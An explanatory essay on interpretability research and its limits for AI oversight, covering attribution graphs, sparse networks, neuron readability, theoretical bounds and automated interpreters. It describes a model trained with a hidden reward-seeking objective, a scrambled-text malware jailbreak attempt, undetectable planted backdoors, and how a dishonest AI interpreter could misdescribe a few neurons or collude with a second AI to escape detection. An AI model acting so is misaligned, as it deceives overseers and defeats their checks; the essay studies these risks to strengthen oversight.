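In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The Dallas features also promoted "Austin" directly. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". In another case, the model had to write a second line to rhyme with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began that line, and when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", it wrote a different line ending in "habit".

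Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that they got satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. On a smaller 18-layer model, the error was 11.5%. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the smaller model's neurons with features, without error nodes to correct for what the features missed, the most likely next word matched the original model's on half of the test prompts.

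The graphs also omit part of the computation by design. A transformer's attention layers determine which earlier words the model draws on at each point, and the graphs take the results as given without explaining them. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude which of three years marked the end of the Second World War. The graph showed that Claude gave the letter next to the right year, but not how it had identified 1945 as the right year.

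The errors can also occur where an overseer most needs an explanation. In one test, a user tried to get past Claude's safeguards by writing a request for malware with scrambled capitals and misspellings. Claude refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace why it refused.

A correct graph can mislead someone who reads it quickly. Lindsey and colleagues also studied the model with a hidden objective, which Anthropic had trained to seek high ratings from reward models. When asked for the best ingredient for a soup, it answered "chocolate". The strongest influence on this answer was a general tendency to recommend chocolate in recipes, and the features for reward models' biases contributed only weakly. Yet suppressing those features changed the answer to "vegetables". An overseer who followed only the strongest path would have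 missed the influence of the hidden objective.

Lindsey and colleagues warn that finding nothing wrong with a model using these methods would be only modest evidence of safety. Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 2024, was also a small model for its time. Other groups have since built similar tools, but the ones Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe are for open models with only one to four billion weights.

### Networks trained to be readable

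Developers could train a network to be easier to understand instead of trying to interpret an ordinary one after training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by forcing most weights to zero throughout training. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had very few connections.

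The models learned to continue computer programs. The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether text that began with a double quotation mark should end with a double or a single one. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it with every other part of the model frozen at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. When the researchers disabled only the circuit, the model could no longer do the task.

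The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another registers which kind it is, and an attention layer copies the kind to the end. Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging the opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers saw that a long list would dilute the average and predicted that the model would then close a nested list with too few brackets. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The explanation predicted a mistake that nobody had been looking for, which is better evidence of understanding than a plausible label.

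A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and to run as an ordinary model of the same ability. If the ordinary model cost $100 million to train, the sparse one would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. Gao and colleagues say it will be infeasible to train leading models this way or to use the method to fully interpret existing ones. They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

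They chose three circuits that looked simple to examine closely, and each took a researcher about a day. Each explanation covers only what the circuit's parts do for one task. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further and tests the surviving weights one at a time. A substantial fraction of them can be explained individually, which is not the case in ordinary models.

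Gao and colleagues see two ways around the cost. One is to work up through smaller models, as Gao's essay proposes, to one as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The other is to train a sparse model to mirror an ordinary one on a narrow but important subject, such as deception. In an early test, changing the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark also changed what the ordinary model wrote.

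### Can people read neurons after all?

In autumn 2026, several researchers argued that ordinary networks had never been as tangled as people had thought. The standard example of a neuron with unrelated functions came from an early image model, where one neuron responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata, who helped popularise the idea of superposition, now thinks the neuron was detecting a V shape common to both. He argues that in language models, a neuron's seemingly unrelated functions mostly develop from one another. One neuron first detected the sequence "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

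If this is right, researchers don't need an autoencoder with its errors. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested parts of the claim on one Chinese open model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, working with Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. Each group measured something different:

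| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | Share of neurons with one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately | About 90%, with 2% to 4% not understood |
| Shone and Dunlap | How often a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once | In about 1% of sampled cases or fewer |
| Tigges and colleagues | Rise in loss after removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations | 2.9% |
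| Tigges and colleagues | How often a second AI could tell from a neuron's description whether a passage would activate it | 95%, against random text |

The 90% is a preliminary estimate and depends on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to steam engines. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The tools, models and criteria have all changed since then, so the two figures aren't directly comparable as a measure of progress.

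The 95% comes from a fairly easy test. A description such as "Colorado" is enough to distinguish a passage about Denver from random text, but may not be enough to distinguish it from a passage about Utah. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron and simulated its strong activations from the description alone. This repaired 73% of the damage that a simulation could repair. They also found that some neurons respond to more than one concept, such as one that responds to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes.

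Bushnaq's doubt about autoencoders also applies to the small rise in loss, which could hide the rare behaviour that worries an overseer most. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models and found a different problem. Larger models need more neurons to stay within the 2.9% limit, even though these make up a smaller share of the total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each word or piece of a word rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000, while the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. These results come from a pseudonymous group's first post, but anyone can check them because the models are open.

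Understanding individual neurons also isn't enough to read the facts a model has stored. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that contributes the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. These neurons mostly represented related concepts, so a person could make sense of them, but none held the fact by itself.

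Chris Potts of Stanford University dismissed Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems easier. That seems too harsh, because the November experiments support the essay's claim about individual neurons. But Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because Hilton's figure concerns what a network does and Cammarata's concerns what its parts respond to. We could know what most of the parts respond to and still understand very little of what the network does.

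Neurons already have some practical uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used them to help an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had added to a model. They also used neurons to help show that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seem to hide it instead. As detectors of harmful text, neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as autoencoder features did in DeepMind's test.

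### What theorems rule out

Better tools could close some of these gaps, but theoretical results limit what any efficient tool can do. Suppose researchers want the smallest set of parts that is enough to produce a certain behaviour. A network with only 100 parts has about 10³⁰ possible sets, too many to try one by one. Federico Adolfi and colleagues showed in 2025 that for many questions of this kind, even in simple networks, no algorithm can give the right answer for every network in polynomial time, under the standard assumption that P and NP differ. Many of these questions remain intractable even if an approximate answer is enough. Some more modest questions can be solved efficiently.

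A 2022 proof by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues bears more directly on misalignment. Under standard assumptions in cryptography, someone who trains a model can plant a hidden behaviour that no efficient test of its inputs and outputs will detect. For some simple types of model, even an investigator with all the weights can't efficiently tell the altered model from an unaltered one. The person who planted the behaviour can trigger it at will with a secret key.

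These theorems show that some networks defeat every efficient method, but not that typical networks do, so interpreting a real model may still be feasible. Finding the shortest delivery route through many towns is also intractable in the worst case, yet software routinely finds excellent routes between real towns. Ordinary training makes many small changes that improve predictions, and nobody has shown that it tends to produce cryptographically hidden behaviour. Gao and colleagues find small circuits by gradual adjustment, without trying every possible set of nodes. Their method leaves in a few useless nodes, which they remove by hand. An overseer could tolerate some useless nodes, but a missing one might matter a great deal.

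Still, the theorems rule out a general method for certifying, in a practical amount of time, that a network has no hidden behaviour. An overseer who finds no hidden behaviour therefore needs a separate argument that the network is one of the easy ones. They might have such an argument if they trained the network themselves and recorded how each structure formed, as ARC plans to do. They would have much weaker grounds for one if the weights came from a developer they didn't trust, or if a capable AI had helped to set them. Researchers can also try to prove things about individual circuits, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated methods of finding circuits that come with such proofs.

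### Short explanations and accurate ones

An explanation simple enough for a person to understand has to leave things out. Ameisen and colleagues show how much is left out, using four versions of one attribution graph for a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym. The completeness score, which has a maximum of 1, measures how much of the important input to each node the graph accounts for.

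| Nodes in the graph | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 236 | 0.87 |

The 28 extra nodes in the second graph add 0.12, while the last 99 add only 0.04. A reader can get the outline from a small graph but needs more and more nodes for the details. The small graph is enough when the outline answers the question, but in the chocolate example the hidden objective was one of the details.

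Better diagrams might improve this exchange, but information theory sets a limit for any knowledge that has no pattern. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to N unrelated yes-or-no questions, each as likely to be yes as no. An explanation that predicts a fraction a of the model's answers correctly needs at least

N × (1 − H(a)) bits, where H(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

H(a) is the uncertainty that remains about each answer. For a million questions, the limits are:

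| Answers predicted correctly | Shortest possible explanation |
|---|---|
| 75% | 189,000 bits |
| 90% | 531,000 bits |
| 99% | 919,000 bits |
| 100% | 1,000,000 bits |

No choice of features can improve on these figures, because large models have memorised many arbitrary facts, such as names and dates. A complete account of one would be enormous even if every neuron were clear. Skills that follow rules can be described much more briefly. For example, a short description of the bracket circuit also applies to new lists.

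Overseers don't have to keep the whole account in their heads. They could look up the memorised facts that bear on one output and ignore the rest, but they would need to know which facts those were. Gao and colleagues also consider it possible that capable models do complicated tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case even the rules, without the memorised facts, would be long.

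### Who does the interpreting

Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person can usually get the overall picture from an attribution graph in one to two hours, when the method works at all. Each graph explains one output word or part of a word. At an hour and a half per graph, an answer made of 400 such words or parts would take 600 hours, or 15 working weeks. Reading neurons directly is no faster. At five seconds each, the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for one piece of text would take almost 400 hours to read.

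So AI systems will have to do most of the interpreting, and to some extent they already do. The descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested came from AI agents that ran experiments on each neuron. Gao and colleagues suspect that automated interpretation is limited mainly by a lack of good parts to describe, which sparse circuits could supply.

The success of automation also has to be measured carefully. Smith and colleagues warn against averaging the quality of descriptions equally over all features, because the most frequently active features may be the hardest to interpret. Suppose an AI correctly describes 90 of 100 features, but the other 10 account for 60% of all activity. An equal average would score the dictionary at 90%, even though the correct descriptions cover only 40% of the activity.

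If the interpreter is an AI, the overseer may have swapped one system they can't check for another. The safest arrangement is to ask the interpreter for claims that a simple program can test. If it says that a neuron detects Colorado, it can write a passage that should activate the neuron strongly, and anyone can run the passage and measure the activation. Agents in the study by Tigges and colleagues wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion words and word pieces. The overseer can also test an explanation by making the change it implies, as when California replaced Texas, and neither test depends on the interpreter's honesty.

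Such tests can still miss a wrong description if they don't include the examples that would refute it. Ameisen and colleagues labelled one feature as "sums ending in 5" when it actually detected a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They could discover such mistakes because they could try every sum of two numbers below 100, all 10,000 of them. No one can list every possible conversation, so a neuron that responds to invoices and also to one secret password might pass every test as an invoice neuron.

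It would be even easier for a dishonest interpreter to describe almost everything correctly and misdescribe only a few neurons. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons. If the interpreter misdescribed 50 of them, an overseer who rechecked 1,000 at random would have less than a 4% chance of finding even one, and would have to recheck about 80,000 to have a 95% chance. A second AI could search for the mistakes, as the critic does in a debate, but this would fail if both AIs were willing to hide the same thing. The overseer could instead use an older, weaker model, which would be less likely to deceive people but more likely to miss concepts that only the stronger model has learned.
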